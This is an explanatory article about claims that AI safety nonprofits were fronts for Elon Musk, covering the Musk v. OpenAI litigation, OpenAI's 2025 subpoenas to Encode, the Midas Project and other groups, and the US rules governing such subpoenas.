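# Claims that AI safety critics are fronts for rival developers

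## OpenAI, Musk's lawsuit and what it means to call a critic a front

A front group presents itself as independent while an undisclosed backer funds and directs it. In disputes over artificial intelligence, the accusation usually arises when a nonprofit criticises an AI company, and the company or an ally responds that a rival developer is behind the criticism. Between 2023 and 2026, people made or hinted at this accusation against charities, ballot campaigns in California and groups that lobby for AI laws. Some of these critics did have financial ties to a rival developer. Many denied having any.

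The best-known case involves OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, who helped found it and now runs a competitor. In 2025 OpenAI was trying to change its legal structure. Musk was suing to stop the change, and dozens of nonprofits that had no part in his lawsuit also objected. OpenAI's ten-year quarrel with Musk led its lawyers to suspect that some of those nonprofits were working with him.

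### From a charity to a public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Musk co-chaired the board and pledged $1 billion. He put in $38 million, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

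By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, far more than donors would give, and should set up a for-profit company to raise it. They could not agree on who would control the company. According to OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk (OpenAI, 2025), he wanted to be chief executive, with most of the shares and board seats, and Sutskever objected in an email that such a structure could make him "a dictator if you chose to". Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

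A year later the board created a subsidiary in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit. Anything above that limit would go to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in charge. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and eventually $13 billion. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023 and announced it that July. Its chatbot competes directly with ChatGPT. xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, as ABC News (2026) reported.

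OpenAI's capped structure put off some investors because it did not offer them ordinary shares, so in late 2024 the company announced a restructuring. The capped subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under this plan, the nonprofit would have given up control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could each block the plan. On 5 May 2025, after talks with the two offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It would appoint the new corporation's directors, could remove them at any time, and would exchange its claim on the subsidiary's profits for a large block of shares.

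Many critics thought the concession was weak. Under the old structure, the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance the two, and the power to dismiss them does not change their legal duties while in office. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* made this objection and added that the finance chief of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, had told analysts that from SoftBank's side "nothing has really changed". OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. By the following spring, its lawyers valued the nonprofit's stake at roughly $200 billion.

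### The lawsuit and the counterclaims

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on whether his claims could stand. He sued again in federal court that August. The federal complaint eventually included antitrust and racketeering claims, but Fortune (2026) reported that only two claims remained at trial. One was breach of charitable trust. Musk argued that he had given money for a specific charitable purpose and that OpenAI had abandoned it. The other was unjust enrichment, the claim that Altman and Brockman had profited from the breach.

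On 10 February 2025, while the case was pending, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer from xAI and a group of investors to buy the nonprofit's assets for $97.4 billion. Musk had also approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about the bid. The board rejected the offer on 14 February. The nonprofit was about to trade its interest in the company for shares, so somebody had to decide what that interest was worth, and even a failed public offer of $97.4 billion made a low figure hard to defend. Musk gained if the restructuring became more expensive, and arguably the charity did too.

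OpenAI countersued Musk on 9 April 2025. Its lawyers described a campaign "designed to take down OpenAI and clear the field" for him. By their account, it began in March 2023, when Musk supported a six-month moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems, days after quietly incorporating xAI. It continued with a demand for internal documents, a stream of insults on X (the social network he owns), the withdrawn lawsuit, letters urging the attorneys general to act, and private efforts to talk investors out of Stargate, a data-centre venture. The last item was the bid, which they called a sham. The offer letter contained no evidence of financing. One of the investors, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed only $5 million and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. The lawyers also said the price was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in a science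 fiction novel that Musk likes.

Most of this list is background. Both legal claims, unfair competition and interference with OpenAI's business relationships, rest on the bid alone. OpenAI used the other items to argue that Musk would do something similar again unless the court stopped him. Its lawyers did not name any outside nonprofit as part of the campaign, but they did treat the moratorium as a rival's manoeuvre, arguing that it would have stalled OpenAI while Musk caught up. People with no stake in xAI also wanted a pause in AI development for safety reasons, and OpenAI did not explain in its counterclaims how to tell their support for a pause from a rival's manoeuvre.

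In August 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). A ruling at that stage decides only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong. In January 2026 she also sent Musk's claims to trial. An OpenAI spokesperson called Musk's suit part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

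The trial opened in Oakland at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Musk said he had realised that OpenAI had betrayed him only in late 2022, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. The defendants replied that OpenAI had spent his donations long before then. The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach.

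The trial ended without a decision on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, stressed that the jury had not ruled on the merits, and Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that the jurors also never reached OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff to build a rival. It adds that the judge excluded nearly all evidence about AI safety, telling the parties that the trial was not about whether AI damages humanity. The jury also did not have to consider whether any of OpenAI's other critics had dealings with Musk.

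Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Press reports in May said only that he planned to appeal, not that he had filed. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought an appeal was unlikely to succeed, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and the jury had, in her words, "a substantial amount of evidence" for its answer.

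The counterclaims were still pending after the trial. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that Musk responded that August to 127 separate allegations, including one that he was "incensed" when he left the board, which he denied. He also raised an unclean-hands defence. Sixteen months after OpenAI first called the bid a sham, that allegation was still unproven.

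### The letter of 15 May 2025

On 9 April 2025, the day OpenAI filed its counterclaims, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. The coalition, which had more than fifty member groups, asked Bonta to stop the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued and hand them to charities independent of OpenAI.

OpenAI's lawyers replied to Bonta on 15 May in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). William Savitt, one of the two who signed it, was also defending OpenAI against Musk and had signed the counterclaims five weeks earlier. The response repeated some of the language in the counterclaims, including the charge that Musk was running a campaign of harassment and misinformation.

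Most of the letter's thirteen pages explain the new structure or argue points of charity and tax law. Obsolete, which obtained and published the letter, went too far in describing it as closer to a rebuttal of Musk's lawsuit than an answer to the coalition. It correctly counted nearly twenty mentions of Musk's name, but only five are in the body, and many of the others are in case names and newspaper headlines in the footnotes.

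The accusation appears in two sentences. Near the start, the lawyers wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, Musk among them, had "sponsored a false narrative about OpenAI to advance their own commercial interests". A page later they wrote that three of the petition's legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". Those positions were that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that it was violating its tax-exempt status, and that sweeping remedies were warranted.

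OpenAI did not allege in the letter that Musk had paid the petitioners, written their petition or told them what to ask for. Its lawyers called them "civic and nonprofit leaders" and offered to keep talking. Sponsoring a narrative is also different from sponsoring a petition. Still, someone who reads both sentences in a reply to a petition is likely to connect them. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, did so when he forwarded the letter to Obsolete with the comment that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk". A separate group of critics, Not for Private Gain, stated that no signatory of its letters worked for a competitor of OpenAI and that it had taken no money from any competitor, including Musk. This is the group's own account and proves little by itself, but OpenAI had offered no evidence for it to rebut.

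The coalition's petition relied on the law of charitable trusts, as Musk's lawsuit had, because OpenAI's public plan at the time was to end the nonprofit's control, and anyone who wanted to stop that under California law would have used the same law. The petitioners did cite Musk's $97.4 billion bid, but it was front-page news and bore directly on what the charity ought to receive. OpenAI's own lawyers evidently did not think that siding with Musk made a person unreliable. To show how much the 2019 structure had helped the mission, they quoted former OpenAI employees from a proposed amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to a case) in support of his lawsuit.

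### Five degrees of connection

"Working with Musk" can mean many things, and much of the trouble in these disputes comes from switching between meanings. A scale of five degrees helps distinguish them. In the invented examples below, a nonprofit called Lantern opposes a merger planned by Norwood, an AI developer whose main competitor is Halden.

| Degree of connection | Invented example | Where the evidence would be |
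|---|---|---|
| Shared position | Lantern and Halden both ask a regulator to block the merger. They have never been in contact. | Public statements |
| Personal or past tie | Lantern's director worked at Halden six years ago and still has friends there. | Career histories |
| Disclosed funding | Halden's owner gave Lantern $200,000, and Lantern lists the gift on its website. | Annual reports, tax filings |
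| Undisclosed funding | Halden's owner sends the $200,000 through a consultant, and Lantern tells reporters that it takes no industry money. | Bank records, contracts |
| Direction by the backer | A Halden executive chooses Lantern's targets and edits its press releases, while Lantern calls itself independent. | Private messages, drafts |

A rival can also help a critic by lending staff or sharing information. Such help ranks on the scale the same way money does, depending on whether the critic admits to it.

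Calling a group a front accuses it of deceiving people about who is speaking, so the word is justified only when a backer funds and directs the group without disclosing it. A shared position is not enough, or every opponent of a company would be a front for its competitors. Past ties are not enough either, because AI is a small field in which the same few hundred people have worked for, funded or sued one another. Musk co-founded OpenAI, co-chaired its board and gave it $38 million, all of it public knowledge, and nobody would call OpenAI a front for him.

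Disclosed funding is the harder case. Money can influence what a group chooses to criticise even when everyone knows about it, and a nonprofit that depends on a rival's donations has a conflict of interest that its readers should weigh. They can weigh it only if they know about the funding, which a front conceals. Undisclosed funding is therefore good grounds for suspecting a front, but proof also requires evidence that the donor directs the group. Donors sometimes want anonymity for innocent reasons, and a hidden donor may leave the group to run itself.

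By this measure, the letter of 15 May established only a shared position. Evidence of anything at the far end of the scale would have been in bank records and private messages, which outsiders cannot normally see. Later in 2025, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed such records from at least seven nonprofits.

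## The subpoenas to Encode, the Midas Project and five other nonprofits

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. During discovery, when each side in a US lawsuit collects evidence, lawyers can send one to people outside the case without asking a judge first. OpenAI had accused Musk in its counterclaims of running a campaign of harassment. By August 2025 its lawyers were sending subpoenas to critics of its restructuring to find out whether he was behind them too.

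At least seven nonprofits have said they received a subpoena. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names all seven and dates two of the deliveries. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode, an AI policy group, received its subpoena in early August. Press reports show only the month by which each of the other four had arrived.

| Recipient | Date served | What it had done | Link to Musk |
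|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Early August 2025 (the group and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin) | Filed an amicus brief against the restructuring; sponsored SB 53, a California AI safety bill | Says it has never spoken to him or had his money |
| The Midas Project | 19 August 2025 (the group and its founder, Tyler Johnston) | Co-published *The OpenAI Files*; organised an open letter to OpenAI | Says it has never spoken to him or had his money |
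| Future of Life Institute | August 2025 (its president, Max Tegmark); 2 October 2025 (the institute) | Organised the 2023 letter calling for the six-month moratorium that Musk supported | Had taken money from him in the past |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | By September 2025 | Opposed the restructuring | Denies any |
| San Francisco Foundation | By October 2025 | Led a petition asking California's attorney general to block the restructuring | Says it has no relationship with him, financial or otherwise |
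| Ekō | By October 2025 | Ran an online campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Denies any; has campaigned against him |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | By October 2025 | Took part in the Not for Private Gain letters | None known; has criticised him publicly |

### Encode's brief of December 2024

Sneha Revanur started Encode in 2020, when she was 15. In 2025 it had three full-time employees and a large network of volunteers. Unlike most of the other recipients, it had taken a formal step in Musk's lawsuit. On 27 December 2024, the day after OpenAI published its restructuring plan, Encode asked the court for permission to file an amicus brief. Musk's side consented, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief, along with one from Delaware's attorney general, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary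 injunction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction that would have barred OpenAI from several business practices until the trial. Encode supported only the part that would have stopped the restructuring and took no position on Musk's antitrust claims. A court considering an injunction that affects people outside the case has to weigh the public interest, and Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) and the attached brief addressed only that issue.

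The lawyers relied heavily on OpenAI's own words. Altman had signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The lawyers argued that if he was right about the technology, the public had a strong interest in who controlled it. Under Delaware law, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a special duty to advance its charitable goals, but directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no duty under the statute.

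Encode also said it expected two safeguards to disappear. The first was a promise in OpenAI's charter that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. Encode's lawyers asked how a company that had to seek a return for investors could legally do that for a competitor. The second was the nonprofit board's power to cancel all equity in the subsidiary if safety required it. Altman had described this power in a 2022 text message, which OpenAI later published.

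Encode's brief ended by arguing that control over AGI was itself a charitable asset, which the nonprofit should not give up to a for-profit company for any sum. Six weeks later, Musk and his fellow investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Encode had in effect already told the court that such a deal would harm the public, which is decent but not conclusive evidence that it was not writing to Musk's instructions. OpenAI maintains that the bid was a sham, and if Musk did not really want to buy the assets, an ally's objection to the sale would not have hurt him.

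In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused the injunction. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, she called such relief "extraordinary and rarely granted." OpenAI dropped the version of the plan that Encode had attacked in May, and the subpoenas came three months later.

### How the papers arrived

On a Tuesday in early August, a sheriff's deputy came to the door with two subpoenas as Nathan Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. One was for Calvin personally and the other was for Encode.

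Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk to go ahead on 12 August, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). A week later, a process server from a firm called Smoking Gun Investigations went to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another advocacy group, had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's change from a little-known nonprofit into a large business. Johnston was travelling in California and heard about the visit from his roommate. He eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the Midas Project.

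The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, broke the story in September. Other outlets picked it up, including Gizmodo, which ran the headline *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy Brained, Sues Nonprofits*. The headline was wrong, because OpenAI had not sued any of the groups. A subpoena is a way to get evidence from someone outside a lawsuit, and it does not accuse them of a legal wrong.

The first reports also made the demands seem narrower than they were, because they focused on Musk and on Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had approached about the bid. Calvin kept quiet about most of the other demands while California was debating SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he did not want the bill to become "a story about Encode and OpenAI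 fighting". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill at the end of September. On 10 October Calvin described the subpoena in a long thread on X, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded the same day by publishing the full list of requests.

### The nine requests

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed the list. OpenAI's lawyers made nine requests of Encode and Calvin. Six concerned Musk, Meta or attempts to buy OpenAI. The lawyers wanted any documents about:

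- Musk's involvement in founding Encode
- gifts, grants, loans or investments from him, made directly or indirectly, including any that he had only contemplated
- coordination over OpenAI with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute
- communications with any of the same four about OpenAI or the lawsuit
- Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI that Encode and the Midas Project had backed
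- the February 2025 bid, or any other bid for OpenAI

The other three requests would have applied in full even if nobody at Encode had ever dealt with Musk. The lawyers asked for the name of every donor, with amounts and dates; all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to it; and everything concerning SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

The demand for donors' names has a reasonable defence. Someone who wanted to hide a gift could send it through a company or a foundation, and Encode might not know where the money originally came from. OpenAI's lawyers could have searched a complete list for names they recognised. The other two broad demands are harder to defend. The lawyers asked for everything on SB 53, including documents about any involvement by Musk. They could have asked for only the documents about Musk and still obtained any evidence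 in Encode's files that he was behind its work on the bill. The wider wording also covered Calvin's texts and emails with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, while the bill was still under debate.

OpenAI's lawyers adapted their requests to each recipient. They asked the Midas Project for all its funding sources, everything it had on OpenAI's governance and structure, and documents about possible investments in OpenAI. The subpoena did not mention SB 53, as Kwon pointed out when he published it too. Johnston said the requests amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee that his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Some of those former employees had talked in confidence for *The OpenAI Files*, and the group also held the private details of the more than 10,000 people who had signed the open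 letter.

LASST reportedly had to search for documents on two other California bills: SB 1047, a safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said her subpoena contained a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta, plus a demand for everything connected to OpenAI's structure and governance. She called it "clearly a fishing expedition".

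Hardly anyone objected to the questions about Musk's money. Thezvi, who attacked most of OpenAI's questions, did not fault the company for asking about Musk's gifts. Johnston wrote that if the lawyers had only asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish" and said no more.

### Jason Kwon's explanation

Kwon began with the lawsuit, writing that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit and that Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in his support. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that a safety organisation siding with Musk raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He added that the company had been asking for some time who paid for Encode's work on the lawsuit and on SB 53, and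 was still curious.

Kwon also defended the use of subpoenas, writing that both sides in a lawsuit use them to gather facts and that a subpoena does not assign fault or carry a penalty. An organisation with no relevant documents could say so, he wrote. He had asked OpenAI's outside law firm about the deputy at Calvin's door. The firm told him that it had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that someone had telephoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

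Days later, Kwon extended the argument to the other groups. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. He defended the request for "all" documents on SB 53 by saying that lawyers normally start with broad language and then negotiate it down. He thought critics were focusing on one word and ignoring the hundreds of others that showed what OpenAI wanted.

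Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had already said that the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She wanted to know whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors.

Kwon had a point about Encode's funding, because Encode's brief in the case doesn't show who pays the group's salaries. Michael Page, a former litigator who had also worked at OpenAI, replied to Kwon that anyone curious about who had paid for Encode's part in the case could read the brief. In it, Encode's lawyers stated only that nobody except the group and its counsel had contributed money towards the brief itself. A weak source, an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, says that Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute and that Musk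 was an adviser to the institute. If the article is right, Encode's closest known connection to Musk was money from a group that he had once helped to fund, which may be why OpenAI's lawyers named the institute in two of their requests. Kwon did not cite this connection in either of his statements.

His remark about timing is also more plausible than Johnston's reply suggests. Johnston objected that the Midas Project was 19 months old. Counting back from October 2025, that puts its founding in about March 2024, a few weeks after Musk first sued. However, ChatGPT had been out for more than a year by then, so people had reason to start a watchdog for AI companies even without Musk's lawsuit.

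The weakest step in Kwon's argument infers who backs a group from the position it takes. Groups that opposed the restructuring agreed with Musk on one question, which is a shared position, the lowest of the five degrees. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, called the inference "ridiculous" because most people in AI safety were sceptical of the change. Most of the groups had not joined Musk's case either. Page noted that LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had not filed briefs in it, and that all three, like Encode, had publicly criticised Musk.

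OpenAI has published very little evidence linking the nonprofits to its rivals beyond a shared position. The only specific clue reported in the press was that the chair of CANI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which led OpenAI to suspect a connection to Musk. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, formerly Tesla Street.

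Kwon also wrote that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only offered comments to harmonise it with other standards. In a letter to Newsom's office, the company had asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. Kwon said in the same statement that OpenAI was among the first to sign the European code, so by his own account the company would have qualified. OpenAI had a commercial reason, unrelated to Musk, to be interested in Encode's lobbying, whether or not its request counts as opposing the bill.

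### What the recipients answered

"Elon isn't involved with Encode," Calvin wrote, adding that Musk did not fund the group, had never spoken to it and was not behind SB 53. He believed OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind all of them. Encode formally refused to hand over any documents. Pro bono lawyers represented the group, which Calvin said saved it thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands.

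Johnston denied ever speaking to Musk or taking his money. He also said that OpenAI's lawyers could have looked up the Midas Project's tax filing, which showed that it "brought in less than $75,000 last year". That figure limits how much Musk could have given in 2024, but it doesn't identify the donors or cover 2025, when *The OpenAI Files* came out. It is therefore better evidence against a large operation than against any tie to Musk. Johnston's public criticism of Musk also weighs against a tie. He had written that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

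Two groups had answered the question about ties to Musk before the subpoenas arrived. The San Francisco Foundation met OpenAI's representatives months earlier to ask about the restructuring, and Bell says her colleagues told them they had no relationship with Musk. Emma Ruby-Sachs, who runs the consumer watchdog Ekō, had also corresponded with OpenAI. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, reports that Ruby-Sachs told the company that over 70 percent of Ekō's income came from small online donations from individuals and that it had run several campaigns against Musk in the past year. One included a Times Square billboard of Musk grinning under a crown.

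A lawyer who suspects hidden funding will not simply accept a denial, since a front would also deny it. Ekō's campaigns are harder to dismiss as evidence against such funding. Ekō was publicly demanding that Musk lose his post running the US government's cost-cutting office, and it is difficult to see why he would secretly pay for that.

### Was it routine?

Lawyers disagreed about how unusual the subpoenas were, though they were partly addressing different questions. The litigator Ray Seilie, whom Belanger quotes from an NBC News report, thought OpenAI was acting in good faith. If its lawyers had wanted to harass Calvin, Seilie said, they could have made him answer questions under oath for a full day. They asked only for documents, so Seilie concluded that they "were sincerely looking for connections between Musk and Encode", even if their suspicion was mistaken.

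This argument makes sense for the questions about Musk, but it does less to explain why the lawyers wanted every document about SB 53. Producing documents is not necessarily a lighter burden than a day of testimony, since a group of three people could spend weeks searching its messages. The lawyers may have had both aims.

Page accepted that OpenAI was entitled to evidence from outsiders about the harassment it alleged if its requests were well founded and narrow, but he thought these requests were neither. He also said that nonprofits often file amicus briefs on public policy and that it was "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He joked that, by Kwon's logic, Delaware's attorney general could expect a subpoena too. Page disclosed that he had worked with several of the recipients on the Not for Private Gain letter.

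James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would matter to the lawsuit. He told Field that demands like these might be appropriate between corporate giants such as X and OpenAI, but were oppressive when aimed at small nonprofits. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the subpoenas "100 percent intended to intimidate", but gave no evidence of intent beyond the breadth of the requests.

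Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for twenty years, said that he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He called it "scorched-earth" litigation, a phrase that the AI researcher Richard Ngo thought "extremely hyperbolic". Lee also said that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, in which case nobody in its leadership had decided to target supporters of SB 53. That explanation was plausible until Kwon replied, because he had seen the full list by then and defended it.

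Much of the dispute is about this particular subpoena rather than the use of subpoenas in general. Kwon was right that parties to lawsuits routinely subpoena outsiders, and lawyers often start with broad requests and narrow them through negotiation. But the request to Encode does not seem to have been narrowed. Kwon said the two sides' lawyers had exchanged civil messages, while Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection.

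### Dissent at OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly to Calvin's thread within hours. He wrote that he was speaking for himself and possibly risking his career, but that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed with Kwon that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight him with what was already public. He said OpenAI should not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

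Achiam compared the episode with an earlier scandal that he considered worse, in which OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing their equity. When one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, made this public in 2024, the company backed down. Achiam concluded from this that OpenAI would lose people's trust if it ever even seemed "to put the little guy in our crosshairs". His objection did not depend on whether any of the groups had ties to Musk, which he did not claim to know.

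Former insiders also criticized OpenAI. Helen Toner, who was on its board when it briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI knew what its lawyers were doing. Musk reposted Toner's criticism and added that "OpenAI was built on a lie", and his post drew almost 30 million views. He plainly enjoyed the criticism and used it, but that does not show that he helped produce it.

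### What happened afterwards

Kwon wrote on 10 October that Encode's lawyers had "denied they had materials in some cases and refused to respond in other cases", and added, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." He complained that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. To force an answer, OpenAI would have had to ask a judge to order Encode to comply. Press accounts mention no such request against Encode or any of the other six. Encode handed over nothing. Johnston told Field that he had so far avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted, although insurers had since refused to cover his group. There is no public account of what, if anything, the other five produced.

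By then, the court had become less receptive to OpenAI's discovery requests. Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported that a magistrate judge temporarily blocked further discovery about Musk's bid and Meta's part in it at the end of August. OpenAI subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute about a month later.

No public evidence shows that Musk funded or directed any of the seven groups' opposition to the restructuring. The 2026 trial did not produce any either, because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. This does not fully clear the groups, since OpenAI never obtained most of the records that could have confirmed or refuted its suspicion. The denials that Encode's lawyers gave in response to the subpoena deserve more weight than a post on X, because a lawyer who falsely tells the other side that documents do not exist risks professional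 discipline.

OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn the suggestion or apologised for it. Kwon repeated it when he wrote about the Midas Project, and the company did not comment to Field before her article came out on 20 October. OpenAI completed the restructuring later that month. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the subpoenas were still troubling people who run charities in 2026, and attributes them to OpenAI's own nonprofit. That nonprofit helped bring the counterclaims against Musk. Those claims were still pending in August 2026, and the magistrate judge had only postponed the questions about the bid, so OpenAI's lawyers may get another chance to ask them.

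## What the law allows when a company demands a critic's donors and messages

No judge is known to have considered whether OpenAI was entitled to the documents that Encode refused to hand over. But the rules are fairly clear, and judges have applied them to similar demands, including one that Musk's company made to a critic.

### From the lawyer's signature to a judge's order

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs subpoenas to people outside a lawsuit. A demand for documents normally goes like this:

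1. A lawyer for one side signs the subpoena in the court's name, notifies the other side and has someone deliver it. No judge reads it first.
2. The recipient complies or sends back a written objection, usually within 14 days. A letter is enough. After that, the recipient does not have to produce the disputed documents unless a judge orders it.
3. The lawyers negotiate, and the side that wants the documents often settles for fewer.
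4. If they cannot agree, that side can give up or file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order production. A judge who grants the motion has to protect the outsider from significant expense in complying.
5. A recipient who does not want to wait for a motion to compel can file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel the subpoena or narrow it.

Ignoring a subpoena is much riskier than objecting to it, because a judge can hold the recipient in contempt of court.

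OpenAI subpoenaed Meta in June 2025 about Musk's bid for OpenAI, Meta objected in July, and in August OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to produce the documents, according to *OpenAI lawyers question Meta's role in Elon Musk's $97B takeover bid*. With Encode, OpenAI seems to have stopped after the group objected.

Either motion goes first to the federal court for the area where the recipient would have to hand over the documents. That court can transfer the dispute to the judge hearing the lawsuit. In May 2026, Joseph Guy went to a court in Virginia to fight a subpoena for his testimony. The court transferred his motion to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where the judge denied it in *Order Denying Joseph Guy's Motion to Quash Subpoena and for Protective Order* (2026). A dispute over a subpoena to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who lives in Oklahoma,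 could have started in a court near his home and moved to California in the same way.

Under Rule 26, a party can demand only information that is relevant to a claim or defence in the lawsuit and proportional to the needs of the case. Relevance is usually easy to show. To decide proportionality, the judge weighs how much the information would help settle the dispute against the trouble and cost of producing it, and considers what is at stake and who has better access to the information. OpenAI lost on proportionality in a copyright case brought by authors whose books it had allegedly used to train its models, when it asked them for a "broad swath" of material from a similar lawsuit against Meta. Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* reports that the judge could not see why OpenAI needed the material or why it would not duplicate what the authors could provide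 in OpenAI's own case.

Rule 45 adds protection for outsiders by requiring lawyers who send a subpoena to take reasonable steps to avoid putting an "undue burden" on the recipient. A judge must cancel or change a subpoena that imposes such a burden. Hughes (2026), in *Arnold v. X Corp*, applied this rule to six associates of Musk. Former Twitter employees were suing over the layoffs that followed his purchase of the company, and they wanted documents and testimony from these men, who had advised him. One was Jared Birchall, whom OpenAI's lawyers named in their requests to Encode as someone who might have acted for Musk.

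Judge Hughes considered how heavy the burden was, how much the employees needed the information, and whether they could get it more conveniently elsewhere. He thought some of the requests looked relevant, but he quashed the subpoenas to all six men because the employees had not first asked Twitter, which was a party to the case. The employees replied that the men might have used personal email or text messages that Twitter did not have. Hughes called this speculation and said it was no reason to start with outsiders. He left the employees free to narrow their requests and try again.

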